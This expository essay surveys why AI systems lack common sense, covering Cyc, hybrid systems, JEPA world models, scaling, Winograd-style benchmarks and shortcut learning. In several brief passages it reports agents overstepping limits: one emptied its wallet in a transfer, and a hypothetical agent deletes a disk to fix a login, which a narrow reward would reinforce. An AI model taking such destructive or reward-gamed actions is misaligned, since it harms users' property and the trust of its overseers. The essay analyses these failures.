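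The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. The man can drive to the airport if the car has fuel, the battery works, the road is open and, in McCarthy's example, nobody has stuffed a potato into the exhaust pipe. The list is endless, so a program that tried to check every condition would never act. If it checked only a few, it would eventually try something impossible, such as driving a car without wheels. Many hidden constraints are conditions of this kind. For pouring wine, one is that the glass doesn't contain a dead cockroach, as it does in Davis and Marcus's example.

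Researchers responded with default rules, which a program applies unless it has a reason not to. In ordinary logic, a new fact can never cancel a conclusion that followed from the old ones. With default rules it can. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an example in which a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? A program can reach the answer from a few rules:

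1. People love their children.
2. A first step is a significant achievement.
3. People are happy when someone they love achieves something significant.
4. Happy people smile.

Suppose the program then learns that the girl took her step at the top of a staircase. To allow for this, a designer could write the third rule with an extra condition:

loves(p, c) ∧ achieves(c, e) ∧ sees(p, e) ∧ ¬abnormal(p, e) → happy(p, e)

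Here p is the parent, c the child and e the event, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The program treats nothing as abnormal unless it can prove that it is. Another rule classifies seeing one's child in danger as abnormal. Once the staircase is added to its facts, the program can prove abnormal(p, e), so the third rule no longer applies and the program withdraws its conclusion that the parent is smiling. If a locked safety gate is added later, the program can withdraw the exception as well. But somebody had to write the staircase rule, and without it the program would still conclude that the parent is smiling.

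Defaults can also produce absurdities. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. By default, things stay as they are, so the gun should stay loaded and the victim should die. But the leading formal methods of the time also permitted a second story, in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Each story contained one exception to the default, so the logic provided no basis for preferring the sensible one. Later methods corrected this error, which no person would have made.

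### Cyc

By the early 1980s, companies were building expert systems, programs with hand-written rules for a single speciality. One of the best known, MYCIN, recommended treatments for bacterial infections. McCarthy (1983) pointed out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that for a patient with cholera bacteria, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN's rules did not include the fact that patients can die before a treatment works.

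Doug Lenat thought that such programs needed the knowledge everybody shares, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down. Lenat (1995) notes, for example, that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He argued that even children's books rarely contain such statements, because telling people something so obvious would confuse or insult them. If he is right, a system that learns from text will be missing the knowledge that text takes for granted. This is one of the best arguments for building common sense in. Its weakness is that a model could learn unstated facts from descriptions of everyday life. For example, a library that never mentions that sleeping people do not eat still describes thousands of people who wake up and then have breakfast.

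Cyc's staff found facts to enter by looking at what ordinary sentences leave out. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns do not. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. The Winograd Schema Challenge later used similar pairs of sentences to test machines. The staff made each fact as general as possible before entering it. "Different horses don't share a leg" could become "different physical objects don't share physical parts". One rule about how living things are classified replaced about a hundred million separate statements, such as "no moose is a mouse".

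Cyc stores its assertions in a logical language called CycL. Each assertion belongs to one or more of about 10,000 named contexts, so Cyc can answer that there are Jedi in *Star Wars* and none in reality without contradicting itself. Nearly all its rules are defaults, and when arguments conflict, Cyc generally prefers the more specific one. For example, if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque. It can also print every step of its reasoning and the origin of every rule it used.

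General-purpose reasoning over so many rules was far too slow. Cyc instead relies on more than 1,100 specialised programs, such as one that looks up whether one place is inside another and one that balances chemical equations. A general theorem prover was meant to handle the rest. Lenat admits in a footnote that his team switched it off after it ran out of time on more than a million requests in a row. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine would find the relevant facts. Cyc's team dealt with that problem by adding a new shortcut whenever an application ran too slowly.

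By 1995, a hundred person-years of work on Cyc had produced about a million hand-written axioms covering some 100,000 concepts, according to Lenat's own account, *CYC*. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) gives a figure of 15 million rules. *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) quotes an essay by the writer Yuxi Liu, who puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or roughly $7 an assertion.

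Cyc did find customers, including Goldman Sachs, which used it for internal monitoring. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that it flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other, so it could infer that these two did. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each statistical link between a mutation and a disease. Some of the chains predicted other symptoms, which researchers could check in patients' records. Lenat and Marcus describe this as a success, though Lenat was describing his own company's work.

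Most AI researchers nevertheless think Cyc fell far short of its aim. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading once people had entered enough knowledge by hand. He repeatedly predicted that this was close, but it never happened. Cyc was also largely absent from the public benchmarks other researchers used to compare their systems, so outsiders had little evidence that 30 million assertions made it more sensible than one million. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Wolfram (2023), who admits he never managed to use Cyc, is kinder in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calling it a magnificent experiment, but one that showed the need to go beyond logic.

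More rules might have helped, but rules can combine in ways programmers do not foresee. In the 1970s James Meehan wrote a storytelling program called TALE-SPIN. One of its rules represented falling as gravity moving someone downwards, and another said that anyone in a river would drown without legs to swim with or friends to help. When a character fell into a river, the program put gravity in the river too and reported that gravity had drowned. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but together they produced an error as strange as those made by neural networks.

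### The case for a hybrid

Davis and Marcus (2015) open with questions that anyone can answer without having considered them before, such as whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. They found substantial progress in only four areas of commonsense reasoning: categories, time, the effects of actions, and rough reasoning about quantities. One reason for the slow progress is that a few everyday situations come up constantly, while a huge number of others come up very rarely. Rule-writers and learning systems will both cover the common situations first, so errors no human would make tend to come from the rare ones.

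Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, who both made their careers in knowledge representation, take up this point in *Machines like Us* (2022). They define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, everyday knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals. They argue that practice can make a system an expert at situations that resemble its training, but that it needs common sense when something unexpected happens, and nobody can collect enough examples of the unexpected. They would not let a machine act on its own unless it had reasons that people could inspect and correct. But an explicit reason can still be a bad one. MYCIN could list the rules behind its recommendations, which might have alerted a doctor to the cholera mistake but did not prevent it.

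Lenat and Marcus do not propose replacing language models with Cyc. They accept that Cyc's knowledge is often too limited, its command of English too weak and its reasoning too slow. Language models are fluent and quick and can discuss almost anything, but Lenat and Marcus found that they made mistakes "that no person would make". In 2023, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Later models handle such questions easily, so the argument has to rest on the general weakness rather than on this example.

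They suggest several ways to combine Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the model's statements and reject those that conflict with its rules. It could generate millions or billions of obvious truths that ordinary text leaves out, for models to train on. It could derive new consequences from a conversation and pass them to the model to put into English. It could also look for a sound argument for the model's answer, so that a doctor, for instance, could see what the answer is based on. The language model, in turn, could translate English into CycL, which would speed up the writing of new assertions.

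The translation is a serious obstacle. Lenat's team asked GPT-3, an early language model, to express in CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day. The result looked nearly right, but in it the date touched the object, and nothing stood for "you". A logical checker can only check the statement it receives, so a mistake in translation can make it approve something false or block something true. Newer models would probably translate better, but even a perfect translation would not help if Cyc had no rule that covered the case.

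Hybrids already work well where people can write down all the rules, as they can in geometry, which has a short list of axioms. In 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems from mathematical olympiads. A language model proposes lines and points to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program deduces what follows from them. A check that only blocked the Lobstar Wilde agent's transfers above a certain sum would be almost as simple, but it would need no common sense. A check that recognised unreasonable gifts in general would need information about what the sender owns, what the recipient asked for, and when people do give everything away.

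In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus writes that Cyc will not serve as a ready-made replacement for language models, but that getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must be done". His later article with Davis on AI's lack of common sense takes the same position. Similarly, an article in Communications of the ACM reports that many researchers suspect hybrids of statistical and formal methods could come close to common sense. That suspicion is not evidence that such a system would make fewer strange mistakes in ordinary life. A direct test would count a language-model agent's absurd errors with and without a large store of everyday rules.

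### LeCun's alternative

LeCun agrees with Marcus that language models in their current form will not acquire common sense, but he does not want people to write it down. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs to build world models, meaning systems whose internal representation predicts what will happen next or what an action will cause. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. The company's first funding round raised $1.03 billion, about five times what Cyc cost over forty years. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that the company had no product or research results of its own at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

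LeCun often compares language models with small children. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun argues that the child learns by watching, not by reading, that unsupported objects fall. Critics reply that one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of the bytes carry nothing new. LeCun counters that a system can learn from data without labels precisely because one part of the data predicts another, but the byte counts alone don't show which side is right.

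The obvious way to learn from video would be to predict its next frame pixel by pixel. At the ECCV computer-vision conference in 2026, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun dismissed this as the wrong problem. Nobody can predict where every leaf on a tree will be in half a second, and a network that tries will spend much of its effort on the leaves. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the missing part instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large version on more than a million hours of internet video while LeCun was still at Meta. Training works as follows:

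1. The training software divides a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these representations and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the representations that the predictor should have found.
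5. The software adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the difference smaller.

For a visible part x, a complete clip y and hidden positions Δ, the software minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where P is the predictor, E the encoder and Ē its copy. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two lists, and only the hidden blocks count. The software does not train the copy directly but makes it follow a running average of the encoder. This matters because the two could otherwise agree to represent every clip by the same numbers. Their predictions would then be perfect and useless.

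Because the target is a representation rather than a picture, the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a moving ball. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as learning which parts of the future are predictable and relevant. But a small detail that is hard to predict, like the cockroach in the wine glass, may still determine what a sensible person would do, and nothing in the formula requires the encoder to keep it.

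### Robots and physical reasoning

Watching videos does not by itself teach a model what its actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. This predictor takes the current representation and a possible movement, and predicts the representation of the next frame. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal and tries 800 random movements in the predictor. It keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal and samples new movements around them. After ten rounds, it makes the best movement, takes a new camera image and repeats the process.

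The team tested the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Each system attempted each task ten times in each laboratory, and the table gives average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
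| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also tested Cosmos, a model that generates video, in one of the laboratories. It took four minutes to plan each movement and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per movement and succeeded with the cup in 80 percent of trials and with the box in 50 percent. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting every visual detail is wasteful, although the comparison involves only one video generator.

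Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, and the improvement over Octo is large. But the system grasped the box in only a quarter of the trials in which that was the whole task. It succeeded in almost two thirds of the trials in which it had to pick the box up and place it, which is surprising because the longer task includes the grasp. The small number of trials and the extra help in the longer task may each explain part of the difference. For that task, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Prediction errors build up over many steps, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

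The model also did well at recognising and anticipating human actions. It identified 77.3 percent of the actions in a test of actions defined by motion, such as moving an object in a particular direction. From videos of people cooking, its five best guesses about what would happen one second later included the right action 39.7 percent of the time, against 27.6 percent for the previous best system. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead. When the researchers connected it to a language model, the combined system scored 84.0 percent on a broad test of questions about videos, but only 44.5 percent on a test that used pairs of almost identical clips and required correct answers about both.

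Tests of intuitive physics also give mixed results. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) showed an earlier V-JEPA model pairs of clips, one of which contained something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. They counted the model as correct if its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip. It was correct 98 percent of the time on one set of simple scenes, while models that predict pixels were close to chance. Bordes and colleagues (2025) published *IntPhys 2*, a test with more complex and varied scenes. People were nearly perfect on it, but most of the models tested did no better than chance.

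LeCun's group has since tried to prove when a JEPA learns the real structure of its surroundings and not just convenient patterns. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a May 2026 preprint by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about a version of JEPA called LeJEPA. They prove that, under certain conditions, LeJEPA recovers the hidden quantities that underlie its input, such as an object's position and speed, apart from a rotation of the coordinates. Planning with the learned quantities then gives the same actions as planning with the true ones. The main condition is that the hidden quantities follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The data must also cover the possible situations roughly evenly.

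They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. When the images came from an arm reaching for goals, R² never exceeded 0.5. This makes the theory harder to use in practice, because most recordings of people and machines show them pursuing goals and include few unusual situations. A second preprint from the same month tested existing world models under more demanding conditions, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the models remain brittle.

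All these results concern objects and movement. The errors of Lobstar Wilde and the PocketOS agent concerned money, ownership and permission, which a camera cannot see. A learned world model might learn about these from other kinds of data, but nobody has yet shown one with broad everyday judgment. Even accurate prediction would not be enough to prevent such errors. V-JEPA 2-AC scores a plan by how closely its predicted outcome resembles the goal picture, so harm that does not show in the picture does not affect the score. LeCun's 2022 design includes a separate module that scores predicted outcomes, and the designers fix part of that module in advance. An agent with that design could correctly predict that a transfer would empty its wallet and still make the transfer, unless the module scored an empty wallet as a bad outcome.

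## The view that common sense can be learned from enough data

Many of the researchers who build large language models expect a model to acquire common sense if it is large enough and trains on enough data, without hand-written rules like Cyc's or a new kind of network. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the historical case for this view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had spent years building their own knowledge of each problem into their programs. This helped at first, but each time, general methods that exploited growing computing power overtook those programs. Sutton doubts, however, that language models are the best application of his lesson, because they learn from what people have written instead of from the results of their own actions.

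### Why predicting text might be enough

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a model cannot predict the next word well without understanding whatever produced the text. His example was a detective novel in which the detective names the criminal on the last page. To predict that name reliably, a model would have to keep track of the clues, the suspects' motives and where everyone was on the night of the murder.

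Ordinary text contains smaller puzzles of the same kind. Suppose a story says that Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben then moves them to his coat. The story continues, "When Anna came back, she looked for her keys in the". The next word is probably "drawer", because Anna doesn't know that the keys have moved. A model that only connects the keys with both places might give "drawer" and "coat" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that also keeps track of what Anna has seen might give "drawer" 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

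Predicting most words takes little common sense, so a small model can greatly reduce its prediction error, or loss, by learning grammar and familiar phrases. Once a larger model has learned those, it can improve only by learning rarer patterns, many of which depend on where things are, what people want and what an action leads to. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that each tenfold increase in a model's size lowered its loss by about 16 percent, provided there was enough data and computing power. Advocates of scale therefore expect larger models to keep learning more about the world.

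There is some direct evidence that learning to predict can produce an internal picture of a situation. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could tell from its internal activity which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to match.

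Othello has a few fixed rules, and the model trained on millions of games. Everyday life is much less regular, and the rare situations that lead to absurd errors have little effect on the average training loss.

Other kinds of data could fill some of the gaps. Pictures show shapes and relative sizes that writers seldom mention, and video shows how things move and what happens when they collide. Recordings of robots pair each movement with its result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to success. A model can therefore learn from its own mistakes, which no human author has described. But it learns only from the results that the reward measures. If an agent fixes a login problem by deleting a disk, and the reward depends only on whether the login works, training will encourage the deletion.

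### The Winograd Schema Challenge

For most of the 2010s, the best-known test of these ideas was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. It consists of pairs of sentences such as:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" must be the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" must be the suitcase, because something fails to fit in a container either when it is too big or when the container is too small. The two sentences have the same grammar and word order, so neither can be used to work out what "it" refers to.

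Levesque's rules excluded pairs that a program could solve using easier clues. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", which a program could solve merely because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test uses only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 percent on average, the same as guessing. People score about 95 percent.

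Such sentences are hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three pairs an hour. When the organisers held a contest in 2016, they started with 60 pronouns taken mostly from existing books and articles, which they judged to be about as hard as the real pairs. Six programs entered, and the best scored 58 percent. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge, but their developers had included only the facts needed for the published examples, and the programs did no better than chance on new ones.

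Three years later the challenge was over. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a program first beat chance on the original collection in 2018, answering 57.1 percent of the problems correctly. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1 percent that November. Both groups used language models trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on pronoun problems, with no hand-written rule about containers.

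This is a striking result for the argument from scale. Two critics of that argument, Davis and Marcus, co-wrote the paper that declared the challenge defeated, but they conclude that common sense remains unsolved. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that clever engineers would find ways to solve this one type of sentence without making machines understand language. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could do it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did.

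The critics had expected that a program would need common sense to pass, so one could accuse them of changing their standard afterward. But some of the sentences were too easy. A 2018 study found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 in the standard set. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. These 37 sentences account for only a small part of the best model's score. Even if it got all of them right by association, it must also have solved nearly 89 percent of the others.

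### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), the group that reached 90.1 percent, were suspicious of their own result. In *WinoGrande*, they asked whether language models had acquired common sense or had found patterns left in the questions by accident. They paid online workers to write new pairs of questions and had three other people check each question. About 53,000 questions passed, and the researchers then used an algorithm called AfLite to remove those that a simple program could solve.

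They first trained a language model called RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discarded those questions. RoBERTa turned each remaining question into a list of numbers. AfLite trained 64 very simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, and had each classifier guess the answers to the rest. A question became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of the guesses about it were right. AfLite removed up to 500 of the easiest candidates, then started again with new classifiers. It stopped when a round produced fewer than 500 candidates. About 12,300 questions remained.

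In one pair that AfLite rejected, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" either exciting or dull. A program can match the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loves and the unpleasant word with the thing he ignores, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. One of the pairs that survived concerns two boys:

- Robert woke up at 9:00am while Samuel woke up at 6:00am, so he had less time to get ready for school.
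- Robert woke up at 9:00am while Samuel woke up at 6:00am, so he had more time to get ready for school.

Here neither boy is described more favourably, and the reader has to work out that getting up later leaves less time before school.

People answered 94 percent of the filtered questions correctly. The best model scored 59.4 percent after training on 800 examples and 79.1 percent after training on about 41,000, while guessing gives 50 percent. These scores are weaker evidence that the earlier ones were inflated than they seem, because the best model was a version of RoBERTa, and AfLite had used RoBERTa to choose which questions to remove. Part of the fall was therefore inevitable. The filter also broke up some pairs, leaving about a third of the questions without a twin, so simple tricks were no longer guaranteed to score 50 percent.

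Scores on WinoGrande rose again as models grew. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 69.2 percent for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and 80.2 percent for a version ten times as large. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. Advocates of scale would predict this rise, although Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the questions flawed.

### Where models stand in 2026

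Newer tests use questions that people still find easier than models do. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions and everyday puzzles about space, time and social life. In one published question, someone adds ice cubes minute by minute to a pan in which an egg is frying, and the reader has to say how many whole cubes are left after three minutes. The sensible answer is none, because ice melts in a hot pan, but the numbers in the question make it look like an arithmetic problem.

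Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in *SimpleBench* that the test has 213 questions with six options each. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. Random guessing would give about 17 percent. Philip, the test's creator, claimed in *Simple Bench* (2024) that people could score over 90 percent while the best models got less than half. The human average later turned out to be 83.7 percent, based on nine volunteers.

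OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7 percent on SimpleBench. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4 percent. Doroshenko's June 2026 list of benchmark records puts Anthropic's Claude Fable first with 81.9 percent. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives a September score of 86.6 percent, marked as unverified, for Claude Fable's successor, Claude Fable 5.1. That score would put a model above the human average for the first time, but the introduction to SimpleBench still lists Claude Fable as the best model, behind people.

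It hardly matters which is right, because the human average comes from 225 answers, 25 per volunteer, and chance alone could have moved it by about five points either way. On this kind of written question, the best models of 2026 do about as well as an ordinary person.

They do much worse with pictures. A Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), describes a test by the research arm of Scale, which supplies training data, and a start-up called Elorian. The test has 522 questions about photographs and short videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked cars, or who in a room really holds the power. People scored 93.1 percent. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 percent, and the median model scored 30.9 percent. Letting models reason for longer did not help, and sometimes made them worse.

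Scale attributes 94 percent of the errors to vision and only 5 percent to reasoning, because the models missed the relevant details in the picture. Advocates of scale might take this as good news, since better vision would then fix nearly everything. But a person notices the glance that matters because they already know that glances matter. If a model overlooks it, the cause could be poor vision or a lack of knowledge about people, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which from the answer alone.

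An experiment with older models does suggest that vision can be the obstacle. ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 접시 가져다달라 했더니 냉장고부터 연 이유* describes how researchers at Bar-Ilan and Tufts universities asked families where they kept things in their kitchens, then gave models photographs of the kitchens and asked them to find items such as spoons. GPT-4o found 8 percent of the items and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 1 percent, while guessing would have found about 6 percent. The researchers then used software to turn each photograph into written descriptions of the cupboards and drawers, for instance that a cupboard was above the counter, directly over the coffee machine. A language model given only these descriptions found 23 percent of the items. Three people who looked at the photographs found 27, 36 and 38 percent.

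### Leaked questions and multiple choice

A high score is weak evidence of common sense if the questions and answers were in the model's training data. The original Winograd sentences have been online since 2011, and language models train on text from the web. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and others, who attributed much of the apparent progress to leaked knowledge, lenient scoring and clues left in the questions. When they corrected for these, the models they tested scored significantly lower.

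SimpleBench keeps nearly all its questions private, so leakage cannot easily explain the rise from 41.7 to 81.9 percent. But developers can still train models on similar puzzles, and a model trained on many trick questions may have learned to look for the trick. Google has tried another approach with Humanity's First Exam, a test of 544 very easy questions about text and pictures. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, a model has to answer the questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. Google also invited the public to send in everyday questions that current models get wrong, so some of the test should not yet be covered by training data.

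Multiple-choice tests create a different problem, because a model can pick the right answer for sounding more plausible than the others without being able to say why it is right. According to Kocijan and colleagues, models from around 2020 that chose the correct answer to a Winograd sentence often could not explain that answer, or even recognise the correct explanation in a list. Current models explain such sentences easily.

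The answer choices also provide hints, since a model given "none" as a possible number of ice cubes has a reason to consider it. SimpleBench's standard instructions go further by telling the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer". Common sense includes applying everyday knowledge unprompted, but these instructions prompt the model to apply it. When the Lobstar Wilde agent emptied its wallet, it wasn't choosing from a list that included a normal-sized gift, and nobody had just reminded it to be realistic. Tests in which a request hides a constraint are closer to that situation.

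### Whether people agree about common sense

All these tests assume that there is a right answer and that nearly everyone knows it. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, checked this assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They collected 4,407 statements from sources that included proverbs, AI training data and volunteers' own suggestions. Each of 2,046 people rated 50 of the statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

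Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of 22 people, 19 agreed, or 86 percent, and 21 expected most others to agree, or 95 percent. If p is the share who agree, the consensus on a statement is

c = 2 × |p − ½|

Consensus, c, is 0 percent when people split evenly and 100 percent when they are unanimous. Here it is 73 percent. Awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view, here 95 percent. The statement's score is √(c × a), or 83 percent. The score is low if either number is low, so a statement scores well only if people agree on it and know that they do.

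Whiting and Watts found that few beliefs were shared by more than a small fraction of participants. People agreed most on plainly worded facts about the physical world, and less on opinions, social life and figures of speech. For example, only 12 of 21 people accepted the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up". *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from Watts's lab, CSSLab, reports that people systematically overestimate what others believe on religious topics, though their estimates on technical topics are almost exactly right on average.

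Nguyen and colleagues then asked 35 language models the same two questions. A model gained points for sharing the majority's opinion and for predicting it correctly, and the researchers compared it with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. Twenty-five models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 percent of people. Within a model family, a model ten times as large scored 8.6 points higher on average, which again supports the argument from scale. But Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, did about as well as one version of GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most capable models, scored higher than only about a third of people.

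These results are weak evidence about absurd errors. Claude 3 Opus lost points for disagreeing with the saying about showing up, although it correctly predicted that most people would accept it. Nine of the 21 people also disagreed, so this was not a mistake that no human would make. A model could score badly because it has unusual opinions about proverbs and still know that people do not give their savings to strangers. Almost all the models did better when Nguyen and colleagues counted only facts or statements about the physical world, on which people also mostly agree.

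Human disagreement is a bigger problem when a machine has to act on an assumption that varies from place to place. Kocijan and colleagues mention a Winograd sentence about a man who is ungrateful to the friend who paid for his college education, which might puzzle readers in countries where college is nearly free. In the kitchen experiment, three people separately marked where they would put each item. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.49 for things like plates and bottle openers but only 0.27 for food containers. More training data could teach a robot where most families keep their containers, but in a particular kitchen it would still have to ask someone or open a few drawers.

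## The view that machines generalise from the wrong features

Many machine-learning researchers think that strange errors in general come from relying on patterns that hold in the training data but not everywhere. The filter behind WinoGrande removed questions that a program could answer using such a pattern, such as matching a pleasant word with whatever the monkey loved. On this view, missing facts rarely cause these errors, so supplying more facts, by hand as in Cyc or through more text, will not remove them if training still rewards the wrong feature.

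### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position alone.

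At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People would go by shape without considering the alternatives, but nothing in the training data favours shape over the other two. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns in every part of a picture, could not have learned the rule about corners.

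Developers often miss shortcuts because they test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as its training data, and these contain the same coincidences. A shortcut shows up only under distribution shift, when the system is used in situations that differ from those in its training data. Networks that recognise cows in a meadow may fail when the cow is on a beach, for the same reason that others mistook dogs in snow for wolves. Standard classifiers also label a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant, because texture was enough to sort the photographs they were trained on.

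Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart. Rats barely see colour, and these were smelling the paint instead. So a machine's errors look non-human partly because its shortcuts differ from ours.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the programs learned rules that people could read, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, which any doctor would know is backwards.

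Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* where the rule came from. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. The records therefore showed the risk to asthma patients who received intensive care, but the project needed to know their risk if they were sent home.

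Suppose that 20 percent of asthma patients would die if they stayed at home and 5 percent would die in intensive care. If all of them go to intensive care, the recorded death rate is 5 percent. A model that predicts 0.05 for these patients has an average loss of about 0.20, while one that predicts the medically useful 0.20 has a loss of about 0.29. Training therefore rewards the error and will push the model towards 0.05, and adding a million records from the same hospitals would not change this. Correcting the model would lower its score on a test set drawn from those records.

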